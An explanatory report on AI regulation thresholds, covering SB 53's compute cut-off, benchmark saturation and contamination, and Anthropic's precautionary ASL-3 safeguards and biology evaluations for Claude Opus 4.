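### How California's advisers would choose a threshold

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million. Newsom objected that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and asked a group of academics for advice.

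In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) treat thresholds as imperfect but necessary. They advise legislators to decide what a policy should achieve before choosing what to measure, because a threshold that suits a disclosure rule may not suit compulsory outside testing. Among measures based on a model's cost, they find compute the most attractive, but they prefer to combine it with other measures. Results of risk evaluations are closer to what legislators care about, but harder to use in practice. The report also recommends letting legislators replace the metric when it stops working, as well as change the threshold's value.

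SB 53 follows part of this advice. It combines compute with revenue, and it requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. However, it can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions. The law also uses the same compute threshold for reporting serious incidents as for running a full safety framework, although reporting takes much less work. By the report's reasoning, the reporting duty could apply to many more models.

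### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that "most of the Claude models we released this year" used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, some considerably less. They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone would miss some highly capable models. It had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation, he said, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

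The state laws count compute from later training as well as pre-training. McCandlish's figure also includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, as he clarified in a follow-up that backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The models he described therefore probably fall outside both laws' definition of a frontier model. However, Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks that Anthropic probably continues pre-training its existing models. If so, the laws would add the earlier compute to the total, but McCandlish's figure may not include it.

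The statement could be true even if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations, as Nesov noted. If either did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must have a framework for that model. But it would not need to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. If no Anthropic model exceeded the threshold, and the company had not begun training one that would, SB 53's duties would not apply to it.

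Outsiders can verify training compute only if the developer shares its records, and McCandlish acknowledged that laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but after the statement he considered a figure four times lower. Even someone who knew which chips a developer used, and for how long, would have to guess the number format. Nesov writes that this choice changes the rate of operations on Nvidia's Rubin chips by a factor of 4.4.

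Critics have also worried that the threshold will cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. But in May 2026, CSIS found only three such models in Epoch's estimates, all from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. A fixed threshold can cover too many models and still miss some at the frontier, because more developers will exceed it as hardware gets cheaper, while the most efficient ones may reach the frontier without exceeding it.

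A simple calculation shows how efficiency weakens the threshold:

compute needed later = compute needed originally ÷ efficiency gain

Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then are three times as efficient. A developer could then match it with 10²⁶ FLOP, right at the threshold, and any further efficiency gain would put an equally capable model below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has argued that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it. A rule based on a company's total research compute would account for this use better than one based on a single model, but it would be less closely tied to any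 particular danger.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. By CSIS's figures, this would raise the number of models above the threshold from three to about eighteen. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would burden smaller developers and help well-funded laboratories. He put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish's disclosure four days later showed that this estimate fits most Claude models poorly. Keeping the $500 million revenue test would also address much of the concern about small companies. The lower threshold would still need regular revision, because efficiency gains would weaken it in the same way.

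### What would trigger federal action

A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would copy the states' 10²⁶ definition. Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that this number has no strong technical basis. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced it when no model on the market had reached it. She wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Under such a definition, developers would find it harder to know before training whether the law would apply to them, and the law would depend on tests that can saturate.

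In October 2026, Politico published the confidential text of a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would set a much higher bar for blocking a model, the strongest form of intervention. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

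Under that standard, the government has to show that a model is dangerous, and inconclusive tests would not give it a case in court. Even a test that clearly showed a dangerous capability might not be enough, because whether the danger is "imminent" also depends on who has access to the model and what they are likely to do with it. A high standard is reasonable for a power to ban products, because a government could abuse that power. But the bill would then need some earlier trigger for testing and disclosure, or officials would rarely have the evidence to meet the standard.

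Federal review before release is voluntary for now. CSIS reports that the White House considered a stronger process after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, but the executive order that followed in June only lets companies offer the government early access. CAISI has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but neither the order nor these agreements oblige a company to act on a bad result.

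Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, is also voluntary. The second draft of its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from January 2025, advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a planned model, decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and measure the risk before release. It sets no compute or test-score threshold. It emphasises what a model adds to existing tools, so it can reintroduce the moving baseline that SB 53 avoids. The guidance could still gain some legal weight through the state laws, which require large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks.

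### Triggers in other countries

Few other governments attach duties to what a model can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have influence over how AI is used but no frontier developer of their own. It covers provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. It also records confirmed absences of such provisions.

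Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the subjects, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. In most of these places, then, a use of AI or a harm that has already happened usually triggers the duty, which falls on the business using the model. That is understandable for a country that cannot easily regulate a foreign developer, but it means a dangerous test result does not trigger any requirements there.

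Schwab and colleagues also apply California's compute threshold outside the state. They use SB 53's definition to decide which places host a frontier developer, and they class France and Canada as middle powers because Mistral and Cohere appear to have trained their models below the threshold. McCandlish's statement casts doubt on this method, since a company could advance the frontier with a model that the study would not count as a frontier model.

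## Sixty benchmarks: how quickly tests saturate

Maldonado's proposal to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities would work only if the tests behind the definition stayed informative between updates. Developers have relied on such tests for years. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explained in early 2025 that their main argument for releasing a model was that it could not do anything dangerous, and that low benchmark scores were much of the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both assessed biological capabilities using GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. Models reached human level on GPQA within a year of its 2023 release.

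*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and rated saturation as high or very high in 29. That count depends heavily on how measurement error was estimated, but the ranking of the benchmarks depends on it less.

### How the researchers chose the benchmarks

The researchers started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. Each benchmark they selected had to be text-only, with public documentation, clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard, and those taken from the reports had to appear in at least five. The researchers found two more by searching highly cited papers and added others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old.

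Twenty-three researchers then recorded 14 properties of each benchmark:

- its release date and number of citations
- the five best scores, the best score in the original paper, and whether anyone had tested models from 2025
- known faults, such as contamination or wrong answers
- the form of the questions, the form of the answers, and the scoring metric
- how its makers produced the questions, how many there are, and in which languages
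- whether the test data is public, and whether the questions follow a template

This selection favours popular tests. None of the 60 benchmarks measures how much a model helps with weapons or hacking, although AIR-Bench checks whether models refuse harmful requests. The results are therefore mostly about general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, which developers use to track progress and decide which models need closer examination.

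### When a gap is only noise

Suppose two models score 94% and 92% on a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of GPQA. The gap is about four questions. If the questions are a random sample of all those the test could have asked, each score has a standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary from sample to sample:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

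This gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for the first model and 1.9 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(1.7² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points, so a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. To meet the usual 95% standard, the gap would have to be about 5 points, or the test would need about 1,250 questions for a 2-point gap to be enough.

Both models answer the same questions, so a sharper comparison looks only at the ones where they disagree. Even this comparison can't show that the higher-scoring model is better. The evidence for it is strongest if the lower-scoring model fails every question the other fails, plus four more. But if two equally good models disagreed on four questions, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. Epoch AI put the standard errors of its own GPQA scores at about 2 to 3 points.

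Akhtar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the five best models on each benchmark:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the best and fifth-best scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the error. The researchers call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. An index of 0.7 means the gap is about 0.6 standard errors.

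However, they calculate the error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions. They do this because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise have almost no calculated error and look unsaturated. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. Treating it as a test of about 22 questions gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92, which is very high. With all 500 questions, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which the researchers would call low, although the best and fifth-best models would still not differ significantly by the usual standard.

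When the researchers repeated the analysis with the full number of questions, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. But the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

The adjustment works reasonably well for small tests. With 198 questions, the cut-off for high saturation is about 2.2 ordinary standard errors, close to the conventional 1.96. With MMLU's 14,000 questions, it is about 6.5, so the benchmark could count as highly saturated on the index even when an ordinary statistical test would easily separate the top models. Some extra allowance is still sensible, because more questions do not remove errors from faulty answers or differences in how testers prompt a model.

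### Saturation and stagnation

The researchers call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a stronger model might still pull ahead.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between best and fifth-best, in points | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
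| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | Very high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | Very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | High |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Low |

LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its top models score only about 79%, so it has stagnated rather than saturated. Its scores converged even though its makers regularly add new questions to limit contamination. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish LiveBench from MATH-500, and some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated without being saturated. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart without good estimates of each benchmark's true ceiling.

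This distinction is important for a safety threshold because a developer could still use a stagnated test to detect a jump in ability, but a much stronger model could gain less than one point on MATH-500. LiveCodeBench, which Magic chose as its trigger, is between these cases. The scores of its top models had already converged considerably, but a gap of 3.9 points remained.

### What predicted saturation

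Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend is weak and not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that considered the benchmarks' properties together, age and number of questions were the most consistently associated with saturation. The 42.9% figure is more worrying for lawmakers, because a legislature might easily take two years to adopt a test and bring a rule based on it into force.

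Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This is partly due to the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error and the index. Adding questions is still useful, since a larger test can detect smaller differences. Tests written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, had both been slow to saturate.

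Several supposed protections against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and avoiding templates did not reliably reduce saturation. English-only tests appeared more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also older, averaging 48.9 months against 32.9. Citation counts had no significant link with saturation once the researchers accounted for age. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also older.

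The researchers also concluded that keeping test data private does not prevent saturation, but they had only four private benchmarks to compare with 56 public ones, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate for private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%, so the data are compatible with privacy helping a lot or not at all.

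FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with mostly unpublished problems, offers better evidence on this point. OpenAI funded it and could see 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used to test models on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the withheld ones. Keeping problems secret can prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a benchmark can still saturate if models get better at mathematics.

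In slides on their study *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation may be especially vulnerable, because officials often cannot update them quickly enough. For instance, the measure that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested to the European Commission in 2025 included MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond among its examples. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now lists both among the 14 "legacy" evaluations in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, along with LiveCodeBench and MATH-500.

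### From release to near-ceiling

The study's scores are from about the end of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Vals AI, another testing company, no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models because scores have saturated. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists the top three scores on 1 September 2026 as 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a gap of about one and a half questions between first and third place.

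Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose even faster. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98%.

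| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Later score | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | September 2020 | 44% (GPT-3) | 86% (GPT-4, March 2023) | Superseded by MMLU-Pro, on which top models passed 89% by April 2026 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | November 2023 | 39% (GPT-4) | 87% (Grok 4, July 2025) | 95% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions in many fields) | January 2025 | Under 10% | Top five still 11 points apart in the study | Replaced in Artificial Analysis's main index by a refined version |
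| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | July 2025 | About 5% | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The MMLU-Pro figure comes from Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Updates Frontier Benchmarks After Latest Model Releases* (2026), and the 2025 GPQA score comes from Epoch AI. MMLU took about two and a half years to reach 86%, and GPQA Diamond took 20 months to reach 87%. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from about 5% to 98% in 14 months, even though its problems can take a specialist days. The tests differ too much in difficulty for these times to measure the pace of AI progress precisely, but the times show that a harder test does not necessarily take longer to saturate.

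Humanity's Last Exam has taken longer to saturate, partly because it is hard and partly because errors in its questions lowered models' scores. Reviewers verified 668 of its 2,500 questions as written, corrected 1,143, and marked the other 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index with a refined set of 1,000 questions.

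### Real gains, leaked answers and faulty questions

A high score can mean that models have mastered the task, that they saw the answers in training, or that the questions are flawed. The rise in mathematics scores mostly reflects real ability. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved within a few months. They include the Riemann hypothesis, for which nobody had a proof that could have leaked into the training data. Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models.

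Faulty questions had nevertheless distorted the FrontierMath scores. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If all 19 faulty problems were unsolvable as written, no model could have scored more than 62% on the original version. Top models stuck near 62% would have seemed to be stagnating when they had reached the highest possible score. The table slightly exaggerates the rise from 13% to 98%, because only the second score is from the corrected version.

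Coding benchmarks have had more serious problems. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to better measure whether models could act autonomously. The model gets a description of each problem and the existing code, and hidden tests check its fix. Completing software tasks without help was a key part of the "Medium" autonomy level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

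Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Most of the faulty tests rejected working solutions, for example because they required a function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

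These faults lower the highest score a model can legitimately reach. If the other 418 problems were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The leading model scored 80.9%, so it would have had less than 3 points left to gain legitimately, rather than the apparent 19. A score of 95% would have suggested that a model had memorized the hidden requirements.

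OpenAI found evidence of that too. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. This proves that the models had seen some of the material in training, but it does not show how much that raised their scores.

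OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so at least about 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes could explain much of this. But even if models went from failing every broken task to passing them all, that would explain only about 30 points of the 57-point rise. Most of the remaining 27 or so points probably reflect real improvement, since OpenAI found much less contamination than in the older benchmark.

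Better disclosure would make such problems easier to spot. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions. A regulator could reasonably require the same of any benchmark a company uses to show its model is below a threshold.

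A sound test can also give very different results depending on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the newest set of ARC-AGI puzzles with ARC Prize's standard software. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9% with a different set-up. Whether this benchmark is saturated therefore depends on the set-up used to elicit the model's abilities. The higher score is more relevant to a safety assessment, because a user might find an equally good set-up.

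### Why replacing a test is slow and costly

Developers need new tasks that are harder but still fair to replace a saturated test. They usually also need human baselines, which are skilled people's results on the same tasks, to judge a model's ability from its score. These baselines become more expensive as models improve because the tasks have to be longer.

In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, estimated the cost of extending METR's "time horizon" tests. These express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Fifty new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each one, would require:

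50 tasks × 2 people × 32 hours = 3,200 hours

The researcher expected this to cost over a million dollars, not counting task design. That implies more than $300 an hour, which seems high for ordinary programming but less so for scarce specialists, especially if some attempts fail and have to be replaced. All of GPQA cost around $100,000, which shocked many academics at the time.

Twenty specialists working full time could complete the 3,200 hours in four weeks. Writing and checking the tasks may well take longer. To make SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and many faulty ones still remained. A new benchmark might be saturated before it is finished, as the METR researcher warned.

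AI is making some of this work cheaper. In their recent audits, both OpenAI and Epoch AI used models to find faulty problems and then had people check the results. This helps with quality control but does not provide human baselines.

### Can harder tests still rule out danger?

The METR researcher predicted that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. METR's own tests already had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which completed more than 80% of the tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. The tests could not show whether it could do a day and a half of skilled work or a week and a half, and a model that can do a week and a half may be much more dangerous.

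Much harder tests exist. The best model scores 12% on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark covering eleven specialist fields, including biology, cybersecurity and AI research. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, so no model could have memorised the solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models a budget of $300 per problem and required a computer-checked proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

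These benchmarks can distinguish between future models for some time, but a low score on them is weak evidence of safety. A model does not need to solve an Erdős problem to help with a cyberattack, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 3%, is the first model to get OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. Specialised tests are more promising if they measure a step that an attacker cannot avoid. GDPx covers some relevant fields, but an overall score could hide a high score in the one that matters.

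Researchers can also avoid contamination by testing models on new questions before the answers are public. In June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten new research problems in a mathematics test called First Proof, according to Howlett (2026), *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. With ten questions, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Larger batches would give more precise scores but cost more.

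Another way to make an easy test informative again is to require consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses simple questions on which the top five models score 96% to 98% in single attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions. Reliability is important for long tasks because a model that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete 20 independent steps without an error only 54% of the time. But an attacker who can check the results and try again may need just one success, so unreliability is a weak reason to consider a model safe.

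The forecast seems likely to be right for general benchmarks, given what happened to FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months. It is less certain for specialised tests, and it does not apply to models well behind the frontier. A low score on GPQA Diamond will still be informative about a small model in 2027, provided the testers tried hard to elicit its capabilities. The developers of the strongest models will more often have to decide without a test that can rule out danger, as Anthropic did when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

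## Claude Opus 4: safeguards applied because danger could not be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released two models under different safety standards. Claude Sonnet 4 had the same baseline protections as the company's earlier models. Claude Opus 4, the more capable of the two, had stronger filters against help with biological weapons and stronger defences against theft of its weights. Anthropic added these measures because it could no longer show through testing that Opus 4 was safe without them, though it had not concluded that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

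### The threshold

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the ASL-3 standard for any model that reached the CBRN-3 threshold. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It reached the next threshold, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help the CBRN weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

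Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A model could therefore trigger ASL-3 without any test showing that it was dangerous.

Most of the evidence concerned biology. Anthropic said in the two models' system card, a report on their abilities and risks, that it ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish those results.

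### Seven evaluations and their results

Anthropic used seven biology evaluations for the CBRN-3 decision, most of them meant to rule out the capability. The most realistic was an uplift trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide its abilities. Deloitte graded the plans. In two "long-form virology tasks", the model had five attempts to work through a complex, multi-step process on its own.

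| Evaluation | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Probing by Deloitte's biosecurity experts | None | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
| Long-form virology tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
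| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' screening | Full success for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Approaching it on three |

Uplift is the assisted group's average score divided by the control group's. People with Opus 4 scored 63% and the control group 25%, so uplift was about 2.5. An assisted score of 70% would have reached the 2.8 limit. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out CBRN-3.

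That was sensible given the size of the trial. The system card gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points, with no indication of whether this is the spread between participants or the error of the average. If it is the spread, then with nine people in each group the uplift figure has a standard error of about 0.5, and the true value could easily be above 2.8. If it is the error of the average, the uncertainty is larger.

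The upper cut-off, an uplift of 5×, may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI, pointed out that 5× the control score of 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not publish the scale, but if scores stop at 100%, the highest possible uplift was 4×, and this trial could never have ruled the capability in.

Opus 4 passed the rule-in cut-off on one of the two virology tasks, which Anthropic treated as a reason for greater concern but not as proof. Other evidence suggested less risk. Every participant in the uplift trial made at least one critical error, and Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons knowledge questions than its predecessors, which had scored 18 of 33. Anthropic put little weight on the weapons knowledge result because human graders had marked the answers too inconsistently for the scores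 to be reliable.

Sonnet 4 also failed some of the rule-out tests. It beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and both of its long-form virology scores fell in the middle zone that called for more evaluation. If failing one rule-out test were enough to require ASL-3, Sonnet 4 would have needed it too. Anthropic instead relied on the evidence as a whole, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like the earlier Sonnet 3.7. The low uplift figure for Sonnet 4 is less reassuring because the trial used an earlier version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable.

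### A decision partly made in advance

The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready before a model needed them, and expected to need practice running them.

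The evaluations gave Anthropic more reason to go ahead with the safeguards. Some outside testers found that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Anthropic released the model while still working out whether it had reached CBRN-3, and observed that this takes longer as models get closer to a threshold. It called the decision to apply the safeguards "precautionary and provisional", and wrote in its announcement that it might remove or adjust them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic also had to rule out the need for ASL-4, and concluded that the model was still far from CBRN-4.

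### What ASL-3 added

Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and protected the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 added classifiers. These are separate language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers, and block a narrow range of harmful content as it appears. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless exchanges. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

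The classifiers mainly target "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Anthropic was less concerned about someone extracting a single fact, because its threat model involved long projects that need repeated help. It also added slower monitoring after the fact, paid outsiders to report weaknesses, and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of finding a new jailbreak. Organisations it had vetted could get exemptions for legitimate work.

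Anthropic applied more than 100 security controls to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. One required two people to approve access to the model's weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because the weights are very large files, this limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. For illustration, a one-terabyte file would take more than a day to copy at 10 megabytes a second.

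### What the biology benchmarks measure

Ho and Berg found that developers used three public benchmarks most often in their biology assessments. The broadest is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe in *The WMDP Benchmark* as 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, they asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms a part of it. They designed the benchmark to measure a model's hazardous knowledge and to check whether researchers had succeeded in removing it.

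Li and colleagues warned that a model with a high WMDP score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. By mid-2025, Ho and Berg judged the benchmark largely saturated and thought many of its questions resembled science quiz questions.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests practical research skills. Anthropic used the parts on reading figures, finding errors in laboratory protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. When the benchmark came out in 2024, models scored well below PhD researchers on protocols, although the researchers could use tools and the models could not. About a year later, Opus 4 had reached human level on three of the four parts Anthropic used. Ho and Berg also doubted how much the protocol questions reveal about misuse. The model has to find an error inserted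 into a published protocol, but an attacker could simply look up the correct version.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, replaced the multiple-choice questions with open ones and often made models find the right paper or file themselves. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and type of task. The near-ceiling scores on the old version had therefore overstated how well models could do the same kind of work in realistic conditions. The new version gives scores room to rise again, but it adds little evidence about danger because neither version tests weapons work.

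The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is closer to the threshold. Its questions cover practical problems in virology experiments, including knowledge that specialists pick up through experience and rarely write down. The model must choose every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the test's 279 questions require images. The report describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

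Anthropic called the VCT saturated in May 2025 because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake. The best score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, and they found it implausible that half the questions were unanswerable. They were right if saturation means scores near a test's ceiling. But Anthropic had set its cut-off at the experts' score, so it could no longer use the test to rule out danger from its models.

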